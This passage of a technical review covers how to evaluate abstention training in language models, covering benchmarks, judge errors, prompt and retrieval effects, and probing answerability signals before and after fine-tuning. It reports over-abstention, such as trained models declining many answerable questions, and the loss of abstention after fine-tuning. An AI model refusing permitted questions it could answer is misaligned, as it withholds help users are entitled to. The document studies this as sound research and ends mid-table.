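If the trained model's curve is higher, training improved discrimination. If the curves coincide, training only moved the model to a different point on the same curve, which a threshold or a different prompt might have achieved with less work. The area under each curve is the AUROC of the score. A developer who can't access the logits, and for whom sampling takes too much compute, can roughly estimate points on the curve using a few prompts that encourage abstention to different degrees.

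### Trained models on newer facts

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested three abstention-trained models on 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could search a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025. The unanswerable questions came from pages created later, so the answers weren't in the search results. They weren't in the models' training data either, as far as the authors could check. One unanswerable question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The retrieved pages cover leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor but not copper, which was added to the wiki in July 2025.

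A model can sensibly guess the answers to some of these questions. GPT-OSS 120B, whose knowledge ends in June 2024, got about 20% of them right without any documents, probably by applying older rules of the game. The benchmark counts such guesses as failures to abstain.

Trust-Align 3B and 7B learned through preference training to answer only from retrieved documents. Abstain-R1 learned through reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and state what is missing. The table shows percentages for these models and the ones they started from. The first two attempt rates for the starting models are estimates from their reported accuracies:

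| Model | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: attempted | Answerable: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7 | about 98 | 49.1 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3 | 43.6 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0 | about 96 | 57.9 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7 | 42.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7 | 75.9 | not reported |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7 | 73.1 | 44.9 |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves models along the trade-off between abstaining and attempting without improving it. They base this on a comparison with 40 other configurations, each a model with its reasoning mode on or off. They define a frontier as the best abstention rate that any of these configurations reached at a given attempt rate or higher. The trained models are on or near that frontier.

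This comparison can't show whether training improved a model's own discrimination, because the frontier comes from different models, many of them much larger. The starting models were also far below the frontier. For example, at an attempt rate of about 98%, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct declined 35.7% of the unanswerable questions, while the best other configuration declined 73.7%. All 40 configurations attempted at least 78.7% of the answerable questions, so the frontier is of little use for judging models as cautious as Trust-Align.

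Comparing each model with its own starting point gives a more mixed result. With the same prompt, Abstain-R1 declined unanswerable questions 12 percentage points more often than its starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and attempted answerable ones only 3 points less often. This suggests that training improved its ability to tell the two apart. The prompt alone had raised abstention by 40 points, so comparing Abstain-R1 with the starting model under an ordinary prompt would overstate the effect of training.

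Trust-Align 3B shows no such improvement. Under the bell-curve assumption, its starting model would have declined about 95% of the unanswerable questions if it had declined as many answerable ones as Trust-Align 3B did. The starting model's accuracy on the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined was 43.2%, not much below its overall 49.1%, so these were not mainly questions the starting model was likely to get wrong. Training therefore lost about half of the correct answers the starting model could give.

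Thakur and colleagues point out that these models were trained on tasks that differ from the benchmark's. Trust-Align was trained to abstain whenever the documents lack the answer, while the benchmark also accepts answers from memory, and Abstain-R1 was trained without documents. The results therefore show how well the methods carry over to a different task, not how well they do the tasks they were designed for. But the difference in tasks explains only part of Trust-Align's over-abstention. The search returned the passage behind the question for 91% of the answerable questions, and Trust-Align 3B still declined 56% of them.

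### Deciding what counts as an abstention

Every measure so far requires sorting the responses into abstentions and answers. Keyword searches miss abstentions with unusual wording, so most recent benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench, the judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If a judge with that accuracy mislabels abstentions and answers at the same rate, a model that declines 3% of answerable questions will appear to decline 14%. It therefore makes sense to check a sample of the labels by hand, especially the apparent abstentions on answerable questions.

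Some responses are hard even for people to classify. Asked about copper horse armor, Qwen3 32B replied that it was not a recognised item and would give zero armor points, but the item exists and gives four. Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, because a model with old information can't know that the item doesn't exist.

The results depend on whether premise denials count as abstentions. Cohere's Command A declined 69.7% of the unanswerable questions, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models averaged 35.1%. Counting denials as well raises these figures to 72.0% and 73.9%. Developers should report denials separately, particularly after training on false-premise questions, because a model that has learned to correct users might also start denying the existence of things that were not in its training data.

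In long answers, a model can also abstain on part of a question by making fewer claims. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts a long response as correct if every claim in it is true or if it makes no claims. By this measure, training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a test that asks for biographies from 5% to 44%. But the trained model refused about 30% of the questions, so refusals could account for much of the gain. Accuracy on long answers therefore needs to be reported with the refusal rate and the average number of claims.

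### Testing on many kinds of question

A model can improve on one kind of unanswerable question and get worse on another, so a single average can mislead. AbstentionBench helps here because it covers six types of scenario:

- questions with no known answer
- questions with false premises
- subjective questions, where the answer depends on personal views
- stale questions, whose answers have changed since the model's training
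- questions about a context that lacks a key detail
- questions where the user's intent is unclear

Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and combined the suitable ones with new versions of three mathematics and science tests, for a total of 20 datasets. To make a mathematics problem unanswerable, they kept its final question and deleted everything before it. This takes little effort, but it also shortens the prompt and removes its context. A model trained on problems made this way may have learned only to notice the missing context, so its developer should test it on subtler problems, such as ones with a single fact missing.

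The 20 models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. More accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining. Models that answered more mathematics questions correctly also tended to abstain more on the altered versions, but on stale questions the more accurate models abstained less.

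The most important result for developers is that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from, DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B, so size and architecture can't explain the loss. Abstention also fell on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. When they let s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed about the same or got worse.

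#### Results on more recent models

The Minecraft benchmark covers 27 models, including several from 2026. They are mostly open models and cheaper commercial ones such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results don't show how the largest commercial systems behave. With one round of document search, Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, declined 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and still attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5 27B declined 36.0% and attempted 99.0%. Neither size nor release date had a statistically significant association with abstention, although larger models answered more accurately. AbstentionBench had earlier found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining.

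The effect of reasoning is less clear in these results. Thakur and colleagues tested 13 models that can run with reasoning on or off. Without documents, turning reasoning on lowered correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average. With documents, the average drop was only 0.9 points; the Qwen3 models improved and most of the others got worse. More than half of the abstentions lost without documents became denials of the question's premise. If denials count as abstentions, the average loss disappears. AbstentionBench already counts a response as an abstention if it points out what makes a question unanswerable, so a shift to denials probably doesn't explain the 24% loss there.

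Developers also publish results for their own models. Wang and colleagues, some of them at Xiaomi, trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B with a reward of 1 for a correct short answer, 0.1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. By the break-even rule, answering pays whenever the model has more than a 10% chance of being right, so this reward only mildly encourages abstention. The table gives results for the version trained with checks on a summary of its reasoning:

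| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable mathematics problems declined | 40.6% | 84.4% |
| Unanswerable SelfAware questions declined | 71.1% | 85.9% |
| TriviaQA: correct | 36.5% | 45.9% |
| TriviaQA: wrong | 61.5% | 27.9% |
| SimpleQA: correct | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 51.1% | 14.2% |

The first two rows include only unanswerable questions, so they can't show whether the model declines nearly everything. The TriviaQA results make that unlikely, since wrong answers fell by more than half and correct answers increased. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from about 37% to 62%. The model was trained on other TriviaQA questions, which may have helped. It was not trained on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, where the share of correct answers stayed about the same and wrong answers fell sharply.

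### Removing the instruction to abstain

Most abstention tests include an instruction that the model may decline. The Minecraft benchmark's prompt, for example, instructs every model to refuse if neither the documents nor its own knowledge contains the answer. Users seldom write such instructions, so a developer also needs to know what the model does without them.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Prompts without the instruction had appeared throughout training, so an unfamiliar prompt format can't explain the drop.

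One possible cause is that the model never said "I don't know" on prompts without the instruction, so training stalled on them. A supervised warm-up with abstention targets on those prompts might have prevented this. The paper gives the result in a single paragraph, without a table or a comparison with the untrained model, so other developers should replicate it before relying on the exact figure.

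Wang and colleagues recommend putting an explicit instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without significantly reducing precision. This approach is reasonable for an application whose developer controls the prompt, but weaker for a model that other people will use with their own prompts.

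The wording of the instruction can also change what a test measures. Thakur and colleagues gave models one passage per question and a stricter prompt that told them to answer only from that passage. The models then declined 93% to 99% of unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of answerable ones. With the usual prompt, which lets a model use its own knowledge, they declined 5% to 19% of answerable questions. For about half of the answerable questions, the models weren't given the passage the question was based on, so many of the refusals under the stricter prompt correctly followed the instruction.

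A developer can separate the effects of training and prompting by testing the untrained and trained models, each with and without the instruction. If the trained model outperforms the untrained one only with the instruction, it has learned to follow that instruction more reliably, but its default behaviour hasn't changed.

### Changing the retrieved documents

A model with access to search receives different documents for every question, and irrelevant ones can change whether it abstains. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. The study counted a question as known if the model could usually answer it without documents, then supplied either ten irrelevant documents, or nine irrelevant documents and one that contained the answer.

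It compared R-Tuning with versions of in-context fine-tuning, which includes documents in the training prompts. One version used only irrelevant documents and taught the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer itself. Another added examples in which a relevant document was present and the target was the correct answer. The table gives approximate percentages, some of them calculated from the rates in the study:

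| Training | Ten irrelevant documents: known questions declined | Ten irrelevant documents: unknown questions declined | One relevant document: all questions declined | One relevant document: all questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 37 | 0 | 86 |
| R-Tuning | 68 | 76 | 7 | 79 |
| Irrelevant documents only | 27 | 58 | 23 | 64 |
| Both kinds of example | 2 | 10 | 0 | 83 |

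When given ten irrelevant documents, the untrained model declined known and unknown questions about equally often, so its abstentions were almost no guide to what it knew. R-Tuning roughly doubled both rates but made the model little better at distinguishing known from unknown questions. The same R-Tuned model declined only 11% of the known questions when given no documents, so testing it only that way would have missed most of its over-abstention.

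Training with irrelevant documents improved discrimination, since the model declined fewer known questions than before and more unknown ones. But it also declined 23% of questions when a document contained the answer, probably because the documents in its training had never been useful. Adding examples with relevant documents fixed this but also removed most of the abstention. None of the four versions did well in both conditions, which is a good reason to test with relevant documents, with irrelevant ones and with none.

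The study also found that better refusals did not always come with better calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Anyone building an application that uses both abstentions and confidence scores therefore has to test each.

#### The search method

How a system searches also matters. Across the 40 configurations in the Minecraft benchmark, one round of search raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% and the average attempt rate from 90.6% to 97.3%. Search improved both rates, whereas much abstention training trades one for the other.

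Further searching undid part of the gain. When models could request up to two more rounds, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. One question was about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the wiki copy was made. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly said that the documents didn't contain the answer. After more searching, it found a page about Magma Cubes, treated the two creatures as the same and listed three sizes.

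More rounds also add text to the prompt, so the extra queries may not be the main cause. Retrieving ten passages at once instead of five lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7% in the 11 models tested. Adding query rewriting and a model that reorders the search results lowered it from 54.7% to 49.8% in a test of 12 models. These differences are small for any one model, but a developer who changes the search system should repeat the abstention test.

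### Changing the wording and the subject

Benchmark questions are often shorter and cleaner than those people ask. In the Minecraft questions, a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse across the plains, comes before the question about the missing fact. When Thakur and colleagues removed the scenario from both the search query and the prompt, correct abstention rose in all ten models tested, from an average of 50.9% to 57.4%. The attempt rate hardly changed. Testing only questions without scenarios would therefore have made the models look more reliable.

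A developer can test whether the model abstains consistently by writing several versions of each test question: one on its own, one inside a longer message, and one in different words. The model should make the same decision to answer or abstain for all of them unless the change affects whether the question has an answer.

The questions also need a text-only baseline like the one for probes. In the Minecraft benchmark, a classifier given the text of the questions without the item names separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.57. With the item names included, it reached 0.80. An unfamiliar name is a fair reason for doubt, but a model that has learned only to decline questions containing one won't decline an unanswerable question about a familiar subject.

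To test how the model handles a change of subject, the test set should include fields that were absent from training, with both answerable and unanswerable questions in each. In An and Xu's experiments, R-Tuning a Llama model on one set of simple facts reduced its accuracy on a different dataset, TriviaQA, by more than half. Separate trade-off curves for each field would show whether the model has become worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones there or just needs a different threshold for abstaining.

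## Testing what training did to the answerability signal

A model's responses can't show whether abstention training changed its answerability signal or only how the model uses that signal when it responds. This matters to anyone who wants to use the signal directly, because a probe fitted before training can fail afterwards even if the model still encodes the information.

### The same questions before and after training

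The test compares a saved copy of the starting model (the old model) with the trained one (the new model):

1. Set aside matched pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions that the abstention training did not use.
2. Give both models the same prompts. Save the hidden states at several layers, both at the last token of the question and at the last token of the prompt. These are different tokens in a chat model, because markers for the assistant's turn follow the question.
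3. Fit a probe on the old model's hidden states, then apply it unchanged to the new model at the same layer and token.
4. Fit a new probe on the new model's hidden states, with the same training questions and settings.
5. Measure how well each model's responses separate the two kinds of question, for example with the commit-abstain margin.
6. Compare the directions in the two models, then swap hidden states or layers between them.

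These invented AUROC values show four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Old probe, old model | Old probe, new model | New probe, new model | Responses, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the readout changed | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.65 → 0.84 |
| The signal moved | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.65 → 0.80 |
| The signal sharpened | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.65 → 0.92 |
| The signal disappeared | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.65 → 0.56 |

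If only the readout changed, the old probe works about equally well in both models while the responses improve. If the signal moved, the old probe does little better than chance but a new one recovers the original score, so the information is still there in a different form. If the signal sharpened, the new probe does better than any probe did before training. If the signal disappeared, even a new probe fails, although that result applies only to the layers, tokens and type of probe the developer tried.

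Small differences in AUROC aren't enough to distinguish these outcomes. With 100 questions of each kind, an AUROC of 0.88 could be off by about 0.05 in either direction, so a rise to 0.91 would be weak evidence that the signal sharpened.

A sharper signal may also be specific to the training data. Luo and He (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, compared ways of judging whether a passage contains the answer to a question. A fixed direction in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B lost less than 3 percentage points of accuracy on average when they applied it to a new dataset. They also trained the model to make the same judgment using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The trained model lost 22 points on new datasets and ended up less accurate than asking the model whether the passage was sufficient. The before-and-after test therefore needs at least one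 dataset that differs from the training data.

#### Scaling and directions

Most probes first standardise each number in the hidden state by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread. When applying a probe to a new model, the developer can keep the old averages and spreads or recompute them. Keeping them, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does when it tests probes on new datasets, shows whether the old probe still works unchanged. Recomputing them shows whether the old direction still separates the questions after correcting for changes of scale. If the probe fails with the old values but works with recomputed ones, the developer can probably keep the direction and just recalibrate.

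The two models' directions are comparable because one model started from the other's weights. Their cosine needs a reference value, though, since noise alone keeps it below 1. Suppose the developer computes the old model's direction from one half of the questions and the new model's from the other half, and finds a cosine of 0.70. That looks like a real change. But if two directions from separate halves have a cosine of only 0.75 within each model, noise explains most of the difference. A rough correction divides the first value by the geometric mean of the other two:

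0.70 / √(0.75 × 0.75) = 0.93

The underlying directions are then nearly the same.

### When the probe reads the response

A new probe at the last token of the prompt can score well by detecting that the model is about to say "I don't know", rather than whether the question is answerable. The model writes its first word right after that token, and after abstention training that word often depends on whether the model will decline. The hidden state may therefore already encode the "I don't know".

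Suppose training raises abstention from 30% to 90% on unanswerable questions and from 5% to 10% on answerable ones. A probe that detected nothing except the planned response would have these AUROCs:

- before training: (1 + 0.30 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.625
- after training: (1 + 0.90 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.90

Training could have left the answerability signal unchanged and only taught the model to act on it, though a developer might conclude that the signal had sharpened.

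One control is to probe at the question's tokens, before the markers that open the assistant's turn, because the hidden states there are less likely to encode the model's response. A language model's hidden state at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so if a passage follows the question, the probe needs to be at the end of the passage instead. The hidden states at these tokens may still partly encode the coming response, so this control reduces the confound without removing it.

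Another control is to compare only questions that received the same kind of response. If the probe still ranks unanswerable questions above answerable ones when the model answered all of them, a plan to abstain can't fully explain the probe's success. In the example above, the trained model still answers only 10 of every 100 unanswerable questions, so a developer would need about 1,000 unanswerable questions to have 100 for this comparison. The signal is also likely to be weakest on the questions that remain, so the fair baseline is the old probe's score on those same questions in the old model, not its score on the whole test set.

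*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) suggests how much the mix of responses can affect a probe's results. It tests a probe that predicts whether any of six answers to a question is correct. Among wrong answers only, the probe's AUROC was 0.61 to 0.64, and it beat a simple measure of first-token uncertainty in two of three models. With abstentions included, the probe beat that measure in all three, by 0.09 to 0.37. This may be because abstentions are easy to detect from hidden states. But the simple measure was also close to or below chance in two of the models, which would widen the gap by itself.

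Questions that get the same response can still differ in how close the model came to declining, so a stricter comparison also matches answerable and unanswerable questions on their commit-abstain margin. A developer could also ask both models to translate each question instead of answering it, so that no question calls for an abstention. If the probe still works under that prompt, it is probably not detecting a planned refusal. A failure would be hard to interpret, because translation may not require information about answerability.

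### Swapping hidden states and layers

Swaps test whether a change inside the model affects its responses. To swap hidden states, a developer runs both models on the same prompt, copies the new model's hidden states at certain tokens into the old model at the same layer, and lets the old model continue. The share of the change that the swap carries over is

share = (score after the swap − old model's score) / (new model's score − old model's score)

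Suppose the old model's responses have an AUROC of 0.65 and the new model's 0.85. Copying the new model's states at the question's tokens into the old model raises its AUROC to 0.67, which is 10% of the difference between the models. Copying the states at the tokens after the question raises it to 0.83, or 90%. At that layer, the two models represent the question itself in much the same way and differ mostly in what information from it reaches the later tokens.

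To swap layers, the developer combines the first layers of one model with the remaining layers of the other. This shows roughly how deep in the network the changed weights matter. The developer should also run both kinds of swap in the opposite direction, from the old model into the new one, because a mixed model can behave in ways that neither original does.

### What post-training changed for authorship and truth

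Few studies seem to have probed answerability in the same model before and after explicit abstention training. Many either leave the model unchanged, as Lavi and colleagues did, or train it and test only its responses. So it is still unclear what abstention training usually does to the signal, and the closest evidence comes from work on other judgments and other kinds of training.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied most of this protocol to six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and the finished assistants post-trained from them. It covers authorship (whether a person or an AI wrote a German text) and the truth of statements, but not answerability, so its results only suggest what abstention training might do.

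Laubrock measures how well a probe or a model's answers separate two groups with d′, which relates to AUROC by

d′ = √2 × z(AUROC)

where z converts a probability into a position on a standard bell curve. A d′ of 0 is chance, 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and 2 to 0.92. The table converts some of the results to AUROC. The "after" column is for supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which most of the change occurred in these two models:

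| Judgment | Model | Probes | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a textbook summary | OLMo 2 7B | at least 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Author of a textbook summary | Apertus 1.5 8B | at least 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Truth of a negated statement | OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Truth of a negated statement | Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

Post-training made answers about authorship worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average fall in d′ was 0.34, similar to a drop in AUROC from 0.60 to 0.50. The effect depended on the prompt's wording, and d′ fell under all three of Laubrock's prompts in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

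Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", showed the opposite pattern. Probes identified the true ones perfectly before and after training, but two base models used this information poorly or even backwards until fine-tuning corrected the problem. These probes read the last token of the prompt, where the response confound is a concern, but it can't explain the scores before training because the models' answers were poor then.

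Classifiers that used only word frequencies matched or outperformed the authorship probes, so the models' hidden states may have carried little information beyond the surface style of the texts.

#### Where the change occurred

Laubrock tested authorship probes trained on base models on their post-trained versions, and vice versa. At the tokens of the text, the average loss in d′ was at most 0.15 at any depth. This test was informative mainly for short chat messages, because many probes on the longer texts scored at the maximum. At the last token of the prompt, the average loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. New probes still worked there, but in four of the six model families they did worse than before post-training on at least one set of texts. In terms of the four outcomes, the authorship signal stayed in place at the text tokens but moved and sometimes weakened at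 the last token.

The swaps gave mostly consistent results. At layer 16 of 32, exchanging the hidden states of the text had no effect on the authorship answers of OLMo 2 or Apertus. Exchanging the states at the tokens after the text transferred nearly all of the difference, or more than all of it. For example, the Apertus base model's d′ fell from 0.43 to −0.42 when it received the fine-tuned model's states at those tokens.

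Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changed the readout, but there are exceptions. In the lower half of Apertus, the states of the text accounted for 22% to 46% of the change in authorship answers. For negated statements, copying only the fine-tuned OLMo 2's states at the statement into its base model reproduced 82% of the improvement at layer 12. The figure was 75% when the question came after the statement, so the model hadn't seen the task when it read the statement. Fine-tuning evidently changed both how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement and how it uses that representation.

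A change in readout can occur before the last layers. When Laubrock combined the first 8 layers of the Apertus base model with the remaining 24 from the fine-tuned model, the mixed model judged textbook authorship at least as well as the base model. The reverse combination had a d′ of −0.50, well below the fine-tuned model's −0.04. Layer swaps need a control task because the swap itself could cause a score this low. On factual statements that training had hardly affected, the mixed models stayed close to the originals, so swapping layers didn't damage the models' judgment in general.

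Post-training also made most of the models react more strongly to the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. If that share rises from 20% to 80%, the odds that a given text is by an AI should rise by a factor of 16. The base models' odds rose by a factor of about 4 at most. In five of the six families, the post-trained model's odds rose by a factor of at least 39. If abstention training has a similar effect, telling a trained model in the prompt that some questions have no answer could sharply change its abstention rate without changing the signal.

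#### Training a readout on purpose

To test whether training data can set the readout, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 authorship judgments of news texts. One version had correct labels and another had random labels. A further version had an unrelated yes-or-no question about each text. The table shows the d′ of the answers:

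| Test texts | Conversations only | Correct labels | Random labels | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Short chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on newspaper and textbook texts but barely changed the probe results at the tokens of the text. On chat messages, the same training made the answers worse than chance, because the model had learned to rely on features that mark AI writing in news but not in chat. Abstention training could fail in the same way if the model learned only to react to unfamiliar names.

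A test of abstention training would benefit from similar extra versions, one trained on the same questions without abstention targets and another with the targets assigned at random. If the signal moves equally in these two models and in the model trained to abstain, the change came from ordinary fine-tuning and not from learning when to abstain.

### Features that exist before chat training

Du and Hu found a signal of impossibility in base models, before any instruction tuning. In an earlier study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found a similar signal for the knowledge boundary, then tested whether a chat model uses it. They searched the Gemma 2 base models with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond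 to something a person can recognise.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest. For each feature, they then computed

separation = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active

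They reversed the subtraction to find features for known entities. To get a feature that worked for all four kinds of entity, they scored each feature by its lowest separation across the four and chose the one with the highest score. The chosen feature for unknown entities responded to "20 Angry Men" but not to the real film *12 Angry Men*.

They next added this feature's direction to the hidden states of the Gemma 2 2B chat model. The model then declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Adding the direction for known entities slightly reduced its refusals and in one case made it invent facts about a non-existent player named Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

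The response confound is a smaller problem here because the features came from a base model and from the last token of the entity's name, so training to decline couldn't have created them. However, the vectors added for steering were about twice as long as the hidden states. Ferrando and colleagues used random features as a control, so general disruption doesn't explain the result, but steering this strong may overstate how much the feature matters in normal use. The study supports the view that chat training connected an existing signal to a new response, though it concerns the knowledge boundary rather than answerability.

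Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a related pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It reports that "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and that features for familiar names suppress them. The model can hallucinate when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default but it doesn't know the fact being asked about. If other models work this way, abstention training could strengthen the default, which would make the model decline more questions of every kind, or it could change what suppresses the default. Better suppression would reduce over-abstention on questions the model can answer.

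### Losing abstention while learning new facts

Developers often fine-tune a finished model on new information, such as company records or recent news. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAT* that this almost eliminated abstention. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct about the death that Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The correct answer was Pope Francis, whose death was too recent to be in the model's training data. Before fine-tuning, the model answered that it knew of no such death. After ordinary fine-tuning on an unrelated set of invented facts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy," and a version fine-tuned with LoRA gave Ringo Starr as the answer.

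One likely reason is that every training example in such a dataset gives a confident answer about an unfamiliar subject. The model learns the new facts, but it also learns to answer when it would previously have declined.

#### The remedy

SEAT, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, changes fine-tuning in two ways. It freezes a randomly chosen 80% of the model's parameters, which limits how far the hidden states can drift. It also makes a copy of each training prompt with an invented name in place of the real subject, and penalises the model for responding to that copy differently from the original model:

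total loss = loss on the new facts + γ × KL(original model ‖ new model)

The number γ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they match. Suppose the original model begins its response to an invented name with an abstention 90% of the time and with an answer 10% of the time, while the new model does so 20% and 80% of the time. The divergence is

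0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15

Training reduces this by restoring the model's original preference for abstaining, while the model still learns the facts about the real subject. The developer doesn't need abstention examples or a separate test of what the model knows.

The table shows the percentage of questions about unverifiable subjects on which human judges found that the model appropriately admitted a lack of knowledge. PISTOL and TOFU contain invented facts, and the news dataset covers events from the first half of 2025:

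| Fine-tuning method | Llama: PISTOL | Llama: TOFU | Llama: news | Qwen: PISTOL | Qwen: TOFU | Qwen: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LoRA | 0.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 15.2 | 5.8 |
| R-Tuning | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 18.9 | 6.8 |
| Replay of other examples | 80.6 | 48.7 | 65.4 | 63.9 | 73.3 | 78.0 |
| SEAT | 95.4 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

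All the methods learned the new facts almost perfectly. SEAT also recalled 99.1% of ordinary facts on average, so it wasn't declining everything. Some of the unverifiable questions contain cues such as the word "imaginary", which makes them easier to recognise. In a harder test, models fine-tuned on PISTOL or TOFU were asked about the other dataset, and SEAT still abstained on 91% to 96% of those questions.

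Both parts of the method contributed. For Llama on PISTOL, freezing parameters alone gave 80.6% and the penalty alone gave 63.0%, compared with 95.4% for the two together. Once the penalty was in place, the choice of which parameters to freeze hardly mattered, so a developer who can't search for the right ones loses little.

#### What happened to the signal

Shen and colleagues attribute the loss of abstention to a shift in the model's hidden states. They plotted these states along the main directions of variation. Before fine-tuning, familiar facts were clearly separate from the invented facts in TOFU and PISTOL. After ordinary fine-tuning on PISTOL, this separation disappeared in the plot, even for TOFU, which the model had never been trained on. With SEAT, TOFU stayed separate from the familiar facts.

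The response confound could explain this. The plots that compare the methods show the final-layer hidden state at the last token, which directly determines the first word of the response. If a model declines unknown questions before fine-tuning and answers them afterwards, those states have to change. Shen and colleagues prove that abstention can't change much unless the final states change, but the same is true of any other change in the response. A plot of a few main directions can also miss a signal that a probe would find.

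Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore have erased the signal, moved it or only disconnected it from the response. A new probe at the last token of the subject's name would help tell these apart. If the signal is still there, a small amount of abstention training might restore abstention. Whatever the cause, a developer should repeat the abstention tests after every later round of fine-tuning, including rounds unrelated to abstention.

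### Two studies of models that read images

Two studies from late 2026 examine abstention in models that answer questions about images, where a question can be unanswerable because the image doesn't show the necessary detail. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, fine-tuned three models to decline such questions. The table gives the percentage of 900 unanswerable questions that each version declined with no added instruction:

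| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 87.7 | 40.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 90.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 94.9 | 88.7 |

The higher abstention rates can include responses that also try to answer. After supervised fine-tuning, up to 31% of one model's responses did both. None of the trained models refused to describe an image, but describing an image is much easier than answering a specific question about it, so this is weak evidence that they don't over-abstain.

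Suresh and colleagues also computed a direction from the models' hidden states before this training. They took the average for unanswerable questions that the model declined and subtracted the average for those it answered. Because every question was unanswerable, this direction mainly reflects the response, not answerability. Adding it raised refusals by 1 to 15 percentage points, while random directions had no clear effect. A developer could compute the same kind of direction in a trained model and check its cosine similarity with the answerability direction. A high similarity at the last token could mean that the probe there is detecting the planned response.

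They built and steered this direction without changing the models' weights, so the experiment doesn't show what fine-tuning did to the signal. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, comes closer to showing this, because it applies the same probe procedure before and after training. The training taught Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer 677 multiple-choice questions about images, none of them unanswerable. The test included questions that were unanswerable because the right option was missing, the options didn't fit the question or the image was the wrong one. For these, the correct choice was "none of the above".

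Zhang's probe reads the logits for the first token of the answer. When its score falls below a threshold, the system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". The threshold is the highest one that stays within a limit on how many correct answers the system may lose on a separate calibration set. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model or system correctly abstained:

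| System | Before answer training | After answer training |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 56.43 | 54.63 |
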